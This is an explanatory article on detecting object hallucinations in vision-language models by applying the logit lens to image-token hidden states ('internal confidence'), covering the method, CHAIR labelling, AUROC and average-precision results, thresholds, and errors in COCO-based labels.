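# Internal confidence: detecting object hallucinations from the intermediate layers of vision-language models

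## Object hallucination in vision-language models and how intermediate layers are read

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text, such as a description of a photograph. Object hallucination occurs when the description mentions an object that is not in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a captioning model that wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a photograph that shows the woman and the phone but no bench.

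The absent object often suits the scene, which makes the error hard to catch from the caption alone. In another example from Rohrbach and colleagues, a caption mentioned a fork beside a plate of broccoli, but the image had no fork. They compared this error with the predictions of two auxiliary models. The model given only the image ranked bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table highest, while the model given only the preceding words ranked fork first. Among the captioning systems they tested, those that hallucinated more also tended to make errors like this one, which the preceding words would predict.

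If the error comes from the words, the model's internal representation of the image may still be accurate, and one could check the caption against it. *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, 2024) does this with a score called internal confidence. It is computed by decoding the model's intermediate states at the image positions into words and checking for the object's name among them.

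### How a picture enters the language model

Jiang and colleagues worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both in versions with about seven billion parameters. Liu, Li and colleagues built LLaVA-1.5, the simpler of the two, from an image encoder, a projector and a language model (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023).

The encoder is CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions so that matching pairs get similar vectors. It cuts a 336 by 336 pixel picture into a 24 by 24 grid of square patches, each 14 pixels wide, and outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of the 576 patches. The projector, a small two-layer network, turns each of these into a vector of 4,096 numbers (sizes from *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, 2026), the same length as the language model's word vectors. The 576 resulting vectors are the image tokens.

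The language model is Vicuna, which has 32 layers in this version by the count in *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). It processes the image tokens like the first 576 words of a text. After them come the tokens of the user's prompt (a token is a word or a piece of one), and then the caption as far as the model has written it. Every position in this sequence carries a vector, its hidden state, and every layer changes that vector by adding to it. In slightly simplified notation from Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*:

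h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + f_l

Here h_l is the hidden state after layer l, a_l is what the attention step brings in from other positions, and f_l is the output of a small network that works on each position separately.

Language models of this type use a causal mask, which gives zero attention weight to later positions, so each position draws only on itself and earlier ones. Since the image comes first, at every layer the hidden states at image positions are unaffected by the user's question or the caption. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that readings taken at these positions therefore depend on the image alone. For example, when LLaVA-1.5 names a chair in the last sentence of a long caption, the hidden states at the image positions are the same as they were before the first word.

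*InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) produces image tokens differently, using a module called the Q-Former between the encoder and the language model. The Q-Former has a fixed number of learned query vectors, which exchange information with the instruction text, gather information from the encoder's output, and become an equal number of image tokens. This number is small; *Video-Teller* (2023) gives 32 for BLIP-2, the earlier model that InstructBLIP extends. Inside the language model, the causal mask still prevents the image positions from attending to the prompt that follows them, but the instruction has already shaped the image tokens. Each token also no longer corresponds to a single patch, and Jiang and colleagues used only LLaVA for their experiments on where objects are in the image.

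### The logit lens

To choose the next token, a language model multiplies the last position's hidden state after the last layer by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one number, called a logit, for each token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With a vocabulary of three words and logits of 3 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "the", the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

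Nothing prevents one from doing the same multiplication earlier in the network. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-2, a text-only model, in a 2020 post and named the technique the logit lens. Midway through the network the reading was often already close to the model's final prediction, and the later layers refined it. For pictures, write k_i for the i-th image token and h_l(k_i) for its hidden state after layer l. The reading is then

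p_(l,i) = softmax(W_U · h_l(k_i))

which is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, at one image position and one layer. The method needs no training and no second model.

### Why image positions might not have decoded into words

The lens has good reason to work on text, because training pushes every text position to predict the next token, so its final hidden state must be in a form that W_U can decode. Layers only add to the vector, so they tend to move it towards that form gradually. Image positions have no such target. The usual training objective, which Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) write out in *LatentLens*, sums over only the caption tokens and conditions on the image. Training still affects image positions indirectly, since caption positions attend to them, but it rewards useful information in any format that later positions can use. An image position could therefore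 encode that its patch shows a dog in a format that W_U decodes into meaningless tokens.

The point applies more strongly to InstructBLIP, because Dai and colleagues kept its language model frozen while they trained the Q-Former on image tasks. LLaVA-1.5's language model, by contrast, had some tuning on conversations about images.

Even so, image patches can decode to words that describe them. Neo and colleagues used 170 photographs, each with one large object, and checked whether the most probable token at each patch covering the object in LLaVA-1.5 matched the object's name. At the best layer for each photograph, it matched for 23.7% of these patches on average. The best layer was on average 25.7 out of 33, counting the input as a layer. Some readings were more specific than the object's name. For example, patches of a patterned sweater decoded to "diam", apparently the start of "diamond",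 and "cross". Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), led by a different Jiang, traced readings through the same model in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* and found words that fit the patches in layers 19 to 26, but few in earlier layers.

There is also evidence that information about an object is in the image tokens that cover it. Neo and colleagues replaced those tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of the 576 tokens, with an average vector. LLaVA-1.5 then left the object out of 72% of the descriptions that had named it before, compared with 2% when they replaced 40 random tokens.

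The logit lens often fails to name the object, though. A figure of 23.7% means that about three in four patches of a large object give some other word first, and in a second model, Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was 6.5%. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) describes patches that decode to commas, articles and prepositions even in late layers. Krojer and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on 15 models, using GPT-5 to judge whether any of a token's top five words related to the picture. Averaged over all layers, the logit lens produced a related word for 24% of image tokens. Their own method, which compares each hidden state with a stored library of hidden states from real sentences, did so for 68%. The logit lens did much better near the output, reaching 60 to 80% in late layers of some models. So when the lens fails to show a word, the object may well still be in the picture and in the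 hidden state.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) raises another problem, which is that a logit-lens reading cannot show whether the meaning was already in the output of the encoder and projector or whether the language model added it in its own layers. This matters for work on hallucination because the language model's tendencies are the suspected cause of the error. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) adds that the lens cannot extract low-level visual features such as position and colour. That seems too strong for colour, because in *Encoded but Unused*, tokens from a plate decoded to "white" and "round" as well as "plate" from the middle layers on.

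### COCO and CHAIR

Counting hallucinations requires a record of what each picture contains. Jiang and colleagues took that record from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs labeled by crowd workers and introduced in *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014). Eight workers per picture marked which kinds of object were present, and others located and outlined the individual instances. The original paper proposed 91 kinds of object. The COCO website lists 80 object categories, which are the ones relevant here, and five human-written captions per picture. The 80 categories cover things with clear boundaries, such as people, chairs and cars, but not sky or grass, so a lawn invented in a caption does not count as a hallucination.

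CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, is the measure that Rohrbach and colleagues built on these labels. The procedure splits a caption into words, turns plurals into singulars, and uses a list of synonyms to match words to the 80 classes, so that "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if it is among the labelled outlines or if one of the human captions mentions it. Each source fills gaps in the other. Annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, which people writing captions also call tables, and captions in turn leave out much of what is in a scene. (Some labelling errors remain even so.) Two ratios follow:

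CHAIR_I = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIR_S = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

Suppose a caption mentions a person, a dog, a bench and a bicycle, and the picture shows all of them except the bicycle. For this caption, CHAIR_I is 1/4 and CHAIR_S is 1. If a second caption, for another picture, mentions a cat and a bed that are both in that picture, CHAIR_I over the two captions falls to 1/6 and CHAIR_S to 1/2.

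CHAIR_S depends heavily on caption length, because a single hallucinated object makes the whole caption count as hallucinated. The systems that Rohrbach and colleagues tested on COCO's standard test split wrote single-sentence captions, and 7.4% to 17.7% of these contained a hallucinated object, depending on the system. Jiang and colleagues measured 51.1% for LLaVA-1.5, which wrote paragraph-length captions. The difference in CHAIR_I is much smaller, with 5.4% to 12.9% for the older systems and 14.6% for LLaVA-1.5. The two studies used different images, so the comparison is rough, but caption length probably explains much of the gap in CHAIR_S.

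### AUROC and average precision

CHAIR grades captions. A detector such as internal confidence instead gives each named object a number, and grading a detector means asking how well those numbers sort real objects from hallucinated ones. Take five named objects and an invented score that should be high for real ones:

| Rank | Object | Score | In the image? | Share of real objects so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
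| 1 | dog | 0.90 | yes | 1/1 |
| 2 | bench | 0.70 | yes | 2/2 |
| 3 | bicycle | 0.50 | no | 2/3 |
| 4 | person | 0.40 | yes | 3/4 |
| 5 | cup | 0.10 | no | 3/5 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. With real objects as the positive class, three real and two hallucinated objects make six pairs of one real and one hallucinated object. Five pairs are in the right order, but the hallucinated bicycle ranks above the real person, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

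Average precision, which papers also write as mAP or AUPRC, is the area under the precision-recall curve. It can be calculated by hand from a ranked list by taking the precision at each positive case, which is the share of positive cases among everything up to that rank, and averaging these values. For example, if the positive cases are at ranks 1, 2 and 4, the precisions are 1, 1 and 3/4, and their mean is 0.92.

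That score isn't directly comparable with the AUROC of 0.83, because the two metrics have different chance levels. For average precision, the chance level is the share of positive cases, here 3/5. If hallucinated objects are the positive class instead, the list is read from the bottom up. Precision is then 1/1 at the cup and 2/3 at the bicycle, so the same detector has an average precision of 0.83 against a chance level of 2/5, while its AUROC stays at 5/6.

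With real captions, the choice of positive class greatly affects average precision, because models name more real objects than hallucinated ones. Both Jiang teams treated real objects as the positive class. The captions that Jiang, Chen and colleagues collected from LLaVA-1.5 contained 4,397 mentions of real objects and 1,842 of hallucinated ones. A detector that assigned random scores to that set would reach an average precision of about 0.70 with real objects as positives, and about 0.30 with hallucinated objects as positives.

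## How the internal confidence score is computed

The logit lens gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each image position and layer. The internal confidence of a word in the caption, such as "bench", is its highest probability across all image positions and layers. The word doesn't have to be the most probable token at any of them. If a patch decodes to "seat" with probability 0.6 and to "bench" with 0.3, then "bench" scores at least 0.3.

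### The procedure

Jiang and colleagues compute the score in five steps:

1. The model writes a caption for the image, for example in answer to "Please describe this image in detail."
2. A matching procedure picks out the object words in the caption. In the COCO experiments these are words that belong to one of the 80 categories, including synonyms.
3. As the model runs, the program saves the hidden state of every image token after every layer.
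4. It applies the logit lens to each of these hidden states.
5. For each object word, it reads off the word's probability in every resulting distribution and keeps the highest.

With n image tokens and L layers, the score for an object o is

c_o = max over l = 1, …, L and i = 1, …, n of softmax(W_U · h_l(k_i))_o

where the subscript o at the end picks out the entry for the object's word. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 576 image tokens and 32 layers, so each score is the largest of 18,432 readings.

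The step that picks out object words can make mistakes. In one published example, LLaVA's caption says that a street sign is clearly visible for drivers and pedestrians. The matching step treated "pedestrian" as a named object, and the word scored 0.00%. A detector using this score would report a hallucination, although the caption never claimed that a pedestrian was there. When Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) re-implemented internal confidence and six other detectors in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, they had to add checks because simple matching could mistake "tablecloth" for "table".

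The maximum works well for small objects. Suppose a clock covers a single patch, and "clock" has a probability of 0.9 there at one layer and close to zero in the other 18,431 readings. The maximum is 0.9, while the average would be about 0.00005. However, one misleading reading is enough to give an absent object a high score.

Taking the maximum over layers also removes the need to choose a layer. Chen and colleagues tested five detectors that use a model's internal states, and internal confidence was the only one without settings to tune for each model. Like the others, it still needs a threshold to give a yes-or-no answer.

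### Object names with several tokens

Many object names take up more than one token, because they contain several words or because the tokenizer splits a word into pieces. Jiang and colleagues use the highest probability that any of these tokens reaches. For "hot dog", this is the higher of the values for "hot" and "dog", so a real dog in the picture could raise the score of a hallucinated hot dog. They acknowledge the general problem that tokens shared by several words add noise.

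Later re-implementations use only the first token. Chen and colleagues, the attention study by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, and *GLSim* (Park and Li, 2025), which introduced a rival detector of the same name, all follow this rule. Under it, the real dog no longer affects the score for "hot dog", but anything that decodes to "hot" does. The original rule takes a maximum that includes the first token, so its score is never lower than the first-token score. The two rules can give different scores to the same word in the same picture, which matters when comparing results across papers.

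It is unclear how much the choice affects accuracy. Park and Li compared three options for their own detector on LLaVA-1.5-7B and got similar AUROCs of 0.837 with the first token, 0.833 with the last and 0.834 with the average. However, they did not try the maximum, and their detector uses the logit lens only to select patches, so internal confidence might be more sensitive to the choice.

The formulas also differ in two smaller ways that can confuse readers. Chen and colleagues report 1 − c_o, so a high value means a likely hallucination. This reverses the ranking but doesn't change how well the score separates real objects from hallucinated ones. Park and Li's printed formula for internal confidence omits the softmax, although their description includes it.

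### A street scene

Jiang and colleagues use a threshold of 0.1 for LLaVA and treat any object that scores below it as hallucinated. They published scores for several of LLaVA's captions, including one that describes a quiet city street with parked cars and trucks, traffic lights, and a few people.

| Word | Internal confidence | Result at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| traffic light | 97.61% | accepted as real |
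| truck | 90.28% | accepted as real |
| car | 47.20% | accepted as real |
| person | 0.44% | flagged as hallucinated |

The top score means that a token of "traffic light" had a probability of 97.61% at one image token and one layer. For "person", the probability did not exceed 0.44% at any image token or layer.

These scores are not the chances that each object is present. The four add up to about 236%, which is possible because they can come from different patches and layers. A score of 47.20% for "car" doesn't mean that the model is uncertain about the car, because the probability at that patch may have been split between "car" and related words such as "vehicle". For the same reason, the flag on "person" is weaker evidence of a hallucination than it may seem, since Jiang and colleagues suspect that patches showing people often decode to more specific words such as "skier" or "girl".

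The threshold is 0.2 for InstructBLIP, 0.3 for Cambrian-1 and 0.4 for LLaVA-NeXT. The last two are newer models that the researchers tested more briefly. They chose these values for use with ProjectAway, the edit that removes flagged objects from captions. They accepted that some real objects would fall below the threshold, because the edit removes real objects much less often than hallucinated ones. Someone who only wanted warnings, and wanted to avoid false alarms, might prefer a lower threshold.

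### Independence from the question and the caption

Because of the causal mask, neither the question nor the caption affects the hidden states at LLaVA's image positions, so the score depends only on the image and the word.

A word's score therefore doesn't depend on where the word appears in the caption, what the user asked, or how the model chooses its next token. One could run only the image through the model, store the highest probability that each vocabulary token reaches, and look up scores in that list later. The list would work for any caption of the image, including one written by a person or a different model.

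Chen and colleagues took captions from LLaVA-1.5-13B, deleted the complete sentences that came before an object, and recomputed the scores of the five detectors that use internal states. Four of the detectors then rated the objects as less likely to be hallucinated. The fifth, internal confidence, did not show this drop, which is expected because it does not use the hidden states of the text.

This independence from the caption is useful if the caption's own words cause many hallucinations. The words "a plate of broccoli" may lead the model to add a fork to the caption, but they cannot raise the score of "fork". Language can still influence the score because the language model's layers process the image tokens.

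Because every mention of an object gets the same score, the score cannot catch some errors. Suppose a picture shows one dog, but the caption describes a dog on the sofa and another by the door. The real dog gives both mentions a high score, so the invented dog goes undetected. In one of the published LLaVA examples, the caption places two people on either side of a church, and both share a single score of 2.10% for "person".

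Tests on COCO do not penalise a detector for this. Chen and colleagues point out that CHAIR has the same weakness, because it checks whether a category is present and does not distinguish between instances. If a picture contains one person and the caption mentions two, CHAIR counts both mentions as correct. A detector could therefore score perfectly on these tests and still miss every invented extra instance of an object that is in the picture.

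Different senses of a word are a similar problem. "Orange" has one score per image, whether the caption means the fruit or the colour.

All of this assumes that the image comes first in the prompt. If the question came before the image, the score could depend on the question, but still not on the caption.

### How InstructBLIP differs

In InstructBLIP, the score can depend on the instruction, because the Q-Former uses it when computing the image tokens. For the same photograph, "umbrella" could get different scores with "What is the man holding?" and "Describe this image". The caption doesn't affect the score, because the model generates it afterwards.

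With 32 image tokens, as in BLIP-2, and 32 layers, each score is the maximum of 1,024 values, one eighteenth as many as in LLaVA. Since no image token corresponds to a particular patch, the position of the highest value doesn't show where the object is.

The effect of the instruction may also show up in comparisons between detectors. Chen and colleagues measured how closely internal confidence agreed with other detectors that use internal states, across six models. Agreement was higher in InstructBLIP and InternVL2 than in the other four. InternVL2 uses a pretrained language model to connect the image encoder to the main language model, so language shapes the image tokens early in both models. Chen and colleagues suggest that this explains the higher agreement, but they did not test it.

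### Present and absent objects

The formula doesn't guarantee that the score reflects what is in the image, so Jiang and colleagues first tested whether it differs between objects that are present and objects that are absent. They took 5,000 random images from a COCO validation set and computed the score for all 80 categories in each, using both LLaVA and InstructBLIP, which gave 400,000 scores per model. Most categories are absent from any given image, so they kept only a random sample of the scores for absent objects.

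In both models, objects present in the image had higher scores than absent ones. Jiang and colleagues show the two distributions side by side but don't give a number for how well they separate.

This comparison is easier than detecting hallucinations. Most of the absent categories are things nobody would expect in the scene, such as a giraffe in a kitchen, whereas hallucinated objects often fit the scene. A low score for the giraffe does not mean that an invented fork beside a plate would also score low. Still, the result shows that the score carries some information about the image.

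### Where in the picture the score is high

In LLaVA each image token corresponds to a patch, so one can also check where a word's probability is high. Jiang and colleagues take the maximum over layers but not over positions:

c_o(i) = max over l = 1, …, L of softmax(W_U · h_l(k_i))_o

This gives one value per patch, and the 576 values form a 24 by 24 map. In the paper's examples, the high values fall on the patches that show the object. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of present and absent objects. If "oven" scored high only because the model expects ovens in kitchens, there would be little reason to expect the high values on the oven itself.

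They also measured this on 55,988 patches that contain an object according to COCO's outlines. They ranked the categories by probability, and the correct one was in the top three for 32.7% of patches and in the top ten for 52.2%. If the ranking covered all 80 categories, guessing would give about 4% and 12.5%. Results varied widely by category. The correct one was in the top three for 92.0% of patches showing a toilet but only 0.5% of those showing a person.

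Two further results suggest that the readings contain information about location. Jiang and colleagues used the maps to outline objects in ImageNet pictures and classified 76.16% of pixels correctly, compared with 67.28% using a map of LLaVA's attention weights. Park and Li used the logit lens to choose the 32 patches most relevant to a word, then compared those patches with the word's hidden state to detect hallucinations. On LLaVA this gave an AUROC of 0.788, while choosing the patches by attention weight gave 0.663.

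However, a high value at a patch may come partly from other patches. The image tokens enter the model row by row, and the causal mask prevents each one from drawing on later ones. Each token can still use information from the rows above and from patches to its left in the same row, so a patch near the bottom of the picture can carry information about almost everything else in it.

### The layers at which patches become readable

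The formula includes all 32 layers, but the patches decode better at some than at others. In a case study of LLaVA-1.5-7B, Jiang, Chen and colleagues looked up the most probable word for image tokens in three regions of a picture. The words matched the patches in layers 19 to 26 but had little to do with them in layers 5 to 18.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues found that when LLaVA produces a real object's name, it attends strongly to the image tokens throughout layers 5 to 26. They also decoded what the attention step adds at each layer, and found that the probability of the object's name was lower in layers 5 to 18 than in layers 19 to 26. They interpret this to mean that the model first gathers visual information in a form that the logit lens cannot decode, and only later expresses it in terms close to words.

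The evidence from decoded words comes mainly from one picture, so the exact boundaries should be treated with some caution, but the average best layer that Neo and colleagues found, 25.7, falls within the same range. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using sparse autoencoders instead of the logit lens. These networks are trained to break a hidden state down into a small number of features, many of which people can describe in words. In the middle-to-late layers, these descriptions match the image much more closely, and the error in reconstructing the hidden states falls. This makes it less likely that the layer range is an artefact of the unembedding matrix.

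Jiang, Chen and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 31, so their readable range corresponds roughly to layers 20 to 27 in the formula for c_o. About 60% of the 18,432 readings come from before that range. Since the score is a maximum, these readings can raise it but never lower it. They will usually make no difference, because a later layer gives a real object's word a higher probability. But if an early layer gives an absent object's word a high probability, including that layer can wrongly raise the object's score.

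### Access and computation

The score requires the model's hidden states and unembedding matrix, so only someone who can run the model and inspect its internals can compute it. An online service that returns only text, or text with output token probabilities, does not provide enough information. Sheta (2025), in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, presented VLM-Lens, an open-source toolkit that helps extract and study hidden states across the layers of open vision-language models.

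The hidden states come from the run that produces the caption, so the model doesn't need to process the image again, but decoding them takes extra computation. Computing an object's logit takes only one row of the unembedding matrix, but the softmax divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary, so decoding each hidden state takes every row.

Vicuna's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Decoding one hidden state therefore takes about 131 million multiplications, and decoding one image token at all 32 layers takes about 4.2 billion. Running that token through the layers takes about 6.5 billion, so decoding adds roughly two thirds to the arithmetic of processing the image. The decoding happens once per image, and scoring more words adds almost no computation because each distribution already contains every word.

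Asking the model about each object separately is slower. When Park and Li asked LLaVA-1.5-7B a yes-or-no question about every object in its caption, it took 8.1 seconds per image. Their detector, which needs only the original run, took 1.6 seconds. They did not report a time for internal confidence, which probably takes somewhat longer than their detector because it decodes all 32 layers instead of one.

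The hardware requirements are modest for the field. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment on a single graphics card, with 24 GB of memory for smaller models and 48 GB for larger ones such as LLaVA-1.5-13B. Most experiments took three to four hours, and the main test set had 5,000 images.

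## Detection accuracy in the original COCO tests

Jiang and colleagues tested whether internal confidence can distinguish real objects from hallucinated ones in the models' own captions. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP each captioned 5,000 images from the COCO training set. The researchers labeled the objects using CHAIR and treated real objects as the positive class.

The baseline was the probability the model gave the object's word when it wrote the caption. For words with several tokens, Jiang and colleagues used the highest token probability. Earlier research had found more hallucinations among words that models predicted with less certainty, and obtaining this probability requires no extra computation.

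### Results

| Model | Images | Average precision, baseline | Average precision, internal confidence | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 5,000 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 5,000 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 500 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Cambrian-1 | 500 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The paper's headline result is a relative improvement in average precision of 47.17% for InstructBLIP and 22.45% for LLaVA. In absolute terms, average precision rose by 0.25 for InstructBLIP, from 0.53 to 0.78, and by 0.11 for LLaVA, from 0.49 to 0.60. The reported 44.68% improvement in LLaVA's AUROC is also relative and corresponds to an absolute rise of 0.21.

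AUROC measures how often a method ranks a randomly chosen real object above a randomly chosen hallucinated one. For objects in LLaVA's captions, internal confidence does this 68% of the time and the baseline does it 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Internal confidence is clearly better, but it still misranks about one pair in three for LLaVA and one in six for InstructBLIP.

The output-probability baseline may have been weakened by taking the maximum probability across a word's tokens. Once a model has generated the first token of a word, the remaining tokens are often almost certain. If a tokenizer splits "frisbee" into "fris" and "bee", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.99, the baseline records 0.99 for the word despite its unlikely first token. In a later re-test that used only the first token, Chen and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.72 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.81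 for InstructBLIP from output probability, against 0.79 and 0.88 for internal confidence. The two tests also differed in other ways, including the images, so the token rule may not explain the whole difference between their results. Still, the advantage of internal confidence over output probability is probably smaller than the original figures suggest.

The score also works on newer models, with AUROC gains of 0.09 for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.10 for Cambrian-1. These results are less certain because the samples were small. In a related experiment on 500 COCO images, only 46 of Cambrian-1's captions (9.2%) contained a hallucinated object. If the detection test had a similar number, an AUROC of 0.83 could easily be off by several hundredths.

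### Interpreting average precision

The chance level for average precision here is the share of real objects in the sample. In the same related experiment, 6.8% of the objects that LLaVA-NeXT named were hallucinated, as were 3.3% of those that Cambrian-1 named. At those rates, random scores would reach an average precision of about 0.93 for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.97 for Cambrian-1. The baseline's average precision of 0.93 therefore mostly reflects how rare hallucinations are, and internal confidence had little room to improve on it.

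(Cambrian-1's baseline of 0.94 is even below 0.97. That would be odd for a score with an AUROC of 0.73, so the mix in the detection test was probably somewhat different.)

The figures for LLaVA-1.5 are puzzling in the other direction. Elsewhere in the paper, Jiang and colleagues counted the objects that the two models named in captions of 5,000 COCO training images:

| Model | Real objects | Hallucinated objects | Share real |
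|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 15,053 | 4,372 | 77% |
| InstructBLIP | 14,178 | 4,545 | 76% |

If the detection test had used all of LLaVA's objects, a baseline with an AUROC near 0.5 should have had an average precision near 0.77, but it had 0.49. Internal confidence's average precision of 0.60 would also have been well below chance, which does not fit with its AUROC of 0.68.

The most likely explanation is that the test used a roughly balanced sample, with about as many hallucinated objects as real ones. The paper does not mention balancing for this test, but Jiang and colleagues did reduce the larger group in their earlier comparison of present and absent objects, so they may have done the same here. They may instead have averaged the average precision of the two classes, in which case an uninformative confidence score would also get about 0.5. But that could not produce 0.93 for LLaVA-NeXT,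 unless they used a different method for the newer models.

If the sample was balanced, the average precision values of 0.60 and 0.78 aren't comparable with those from tests that keep the natural mix of real and hallucinated objects. AUROC doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on the mix.

### What a flag means in practice

Users can't tell from AUROC how likely a flagged object is to be hallucinated, because that depends on how common hallucinations are.

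In LLaVA's captions, 22.5% of named objects are hallucinated, or 225 in every 1,000. A detector that caught 70% of hallucinated objects and wrongly flagged 30% of real ones would have an AUROC of about 0.77 if the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width. That is between the original results for LLaVA and InstructBLIP.

- Of the 225 hallucinated objects, it flags about 158.
- Of the 775 real objects, it flags about 233.

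About 40% of the roughly 390 flagged objects are hallucinated, compared with 22.5% of all objects and about 11% of unflagged ones. The flags therefore help identify hallucinations, but most are false alarms, so an application that deleted every flagged object would delete more real objects than hallucinated ones.

When a model hallucinates less, a larger share of the same detector's alarms are false. The next table keeps the 70% and 30% and changes only the share of hallucinated objects. The figure for Gemma-4-E4B, a newer open model, comes from Chen and colleagues.

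| Model that supplies the share | Hallucinated objects | Correct flags per 1,000 objects | False alarms per 1,000 objects | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 22.5% | 158 | 233 | 40% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 15.1% | 106 | 255 | 29% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 6.8% | 48 | 280 | 15% |
| Cambrian-1 | 3.3% | 23 | 290 | 7% |

Raising the threshold for accepting objects would flag even more real objects as hallucinations, while lowering it would reduce these false alarms but miss more hallucinations. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a detector that better separates real objects from hallucinated ones.

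### How the thresholds were set

AUROC and average precision summarise performance across all thresholds, so they don't show how well any particular threshold works. Jiang and colleagues use four thresholds, ranging from 0.1 for LLaVA-1.5 to 0.4 for LLaVA-NeXT, but do not explain how they chose them or report what share of real and hallucinated objects falls below each one.

The paper describes the threshold as favouring precision over recall, with real objects as the positive class. An object above the threshold is therefore likely to be real, but some real objects fall below it and are flagged as hallucinations. If hallucinations are treated as the positive class instead, the same threshold favours recall over precision.

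The detector's results can depend heavily on the exact threshold. In one published InstructBLIP example, the caption calls an aircraft on a runway an "airplane" and then a "plane". The first word scores 56.59% and the second 19.46%, so at a threshold of 0.2 the detector accepts "airplane" and flags "plane", although both words refer to the same aircraft.

A threshold that suits one model may not suit another, because models spread their probabilities differently. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) shows this with a different score, the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether an object is in the image. Rejecting the same 35% of named objects required a threshold of 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

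If labelled captions are available, one can compute the share of hallucinations caught and the share of real objects wrongly flagged at each candidate threshold, then choose a threshold based on which error is worse. Wang and Lai's method needs no labels at the time of use. It stores scores from earlier captions and rejects a fixed share of objects, such as the riskiest 20%. The same method could be applied to internal confidence, but it controls how many objects are flagged and doesn't directly control how many flags are wrong. If 3% of objects are hallucinated and the detector flags 20%, at least 85% of the flags are false alarms.

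### Errors in the CHAIR labels

All of these accuracy figures were calculated as if CHAIR's labels were correct. Some of the labels are wrong, either because CHAIR misreads the caption or because COCO's record of the image is incomplete or mistaken.

CHAIR's word matching, which *THRONE* (2024) describes as hard-rule extraction, depends on a list of synonyms. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) points out that without the list, a model that wrote "dog" could appear to hallucinate because the human captions said "puppy". Rohrbach and colleagues also added a rule for two-word names, so that "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog. But no list is complete, and the test ignores any object whose name isn't on the list.

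Matching words also ignores their context. Chen and colleagues give several examples:

- "Orange" counts as the fruit even when it describes a colour.
- A caption of an empty park may say that it looks like a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon. CHAIR counts "people" as a hallucination, although the caption never claims that anyone is there.
- If a caption quotes a shirt that says "cat in the house", CHAIR counts a cat.

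Wang and Lai found further counting errors in CHAIR's script. It can reduce "seated" to "seat" and count it as a chair, or count the verb "tied" as a necktie. It also counts the dog in "no dog". Wang and Lai wrote rules to remove colour words, verbs and negations, and applied them to captions of 500 COCO images. The rules removed 127 of 440 apparent hallucinations (29%) for Qwen3-VL-8B, but only 9 of 431 (2%) for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

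So these errors probably had little effect on the original LLaVA results, but they matter a lot for some newer models, which write longer, more descriptive captions. The 2% figure probably underestimates the total share of misread words, since the rules don't cover hypothetical mentions, such as the "drivers and pedestrians" in the LLaVA caption about who could see a street sign.

As mentioned earlier, CHAIR also doesn't tell instances of the same category apart.

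The second source of error is COCO's labels. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked the labels used in POPE, a benchmark that asks models yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. Two people relabelled 500 COCO images by consensus.

| Original COCO label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Object absent | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most wrong "present" labels involved look-alikes, such as parsley labelled as broccoli or a scooter labelled as a motorcycle. Most wrong "absent" labels involved objects that were hard to see, such as people in the background or chairs behind a tennis player. The ambiguous cases depended on definitions, for instance whether a teddy bear is a bear.

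Even a small number of wrong labels can make up a noticeable share of the apparent hallucinations, because models name very few of the absent categories. The error rate for absent objects was 1.7%, and only 0.3% when POPE chose them at random. LLaVA's 4,372 hallucinated objects came from 5,000 images with roughly 77 absent categories each, or about 11 for every 1,000 absent labels. At an error rate of 0.3%, three of those 1,000 labels are wrong. If LLaVA named just one of the three missed objects, about 9% of its apparent hallucinations would be correct. This estimate is rough, and the true share could be lower because CHAIR also accepts objects that the human captions mention and a model may overlook the same objects that annotators missed.

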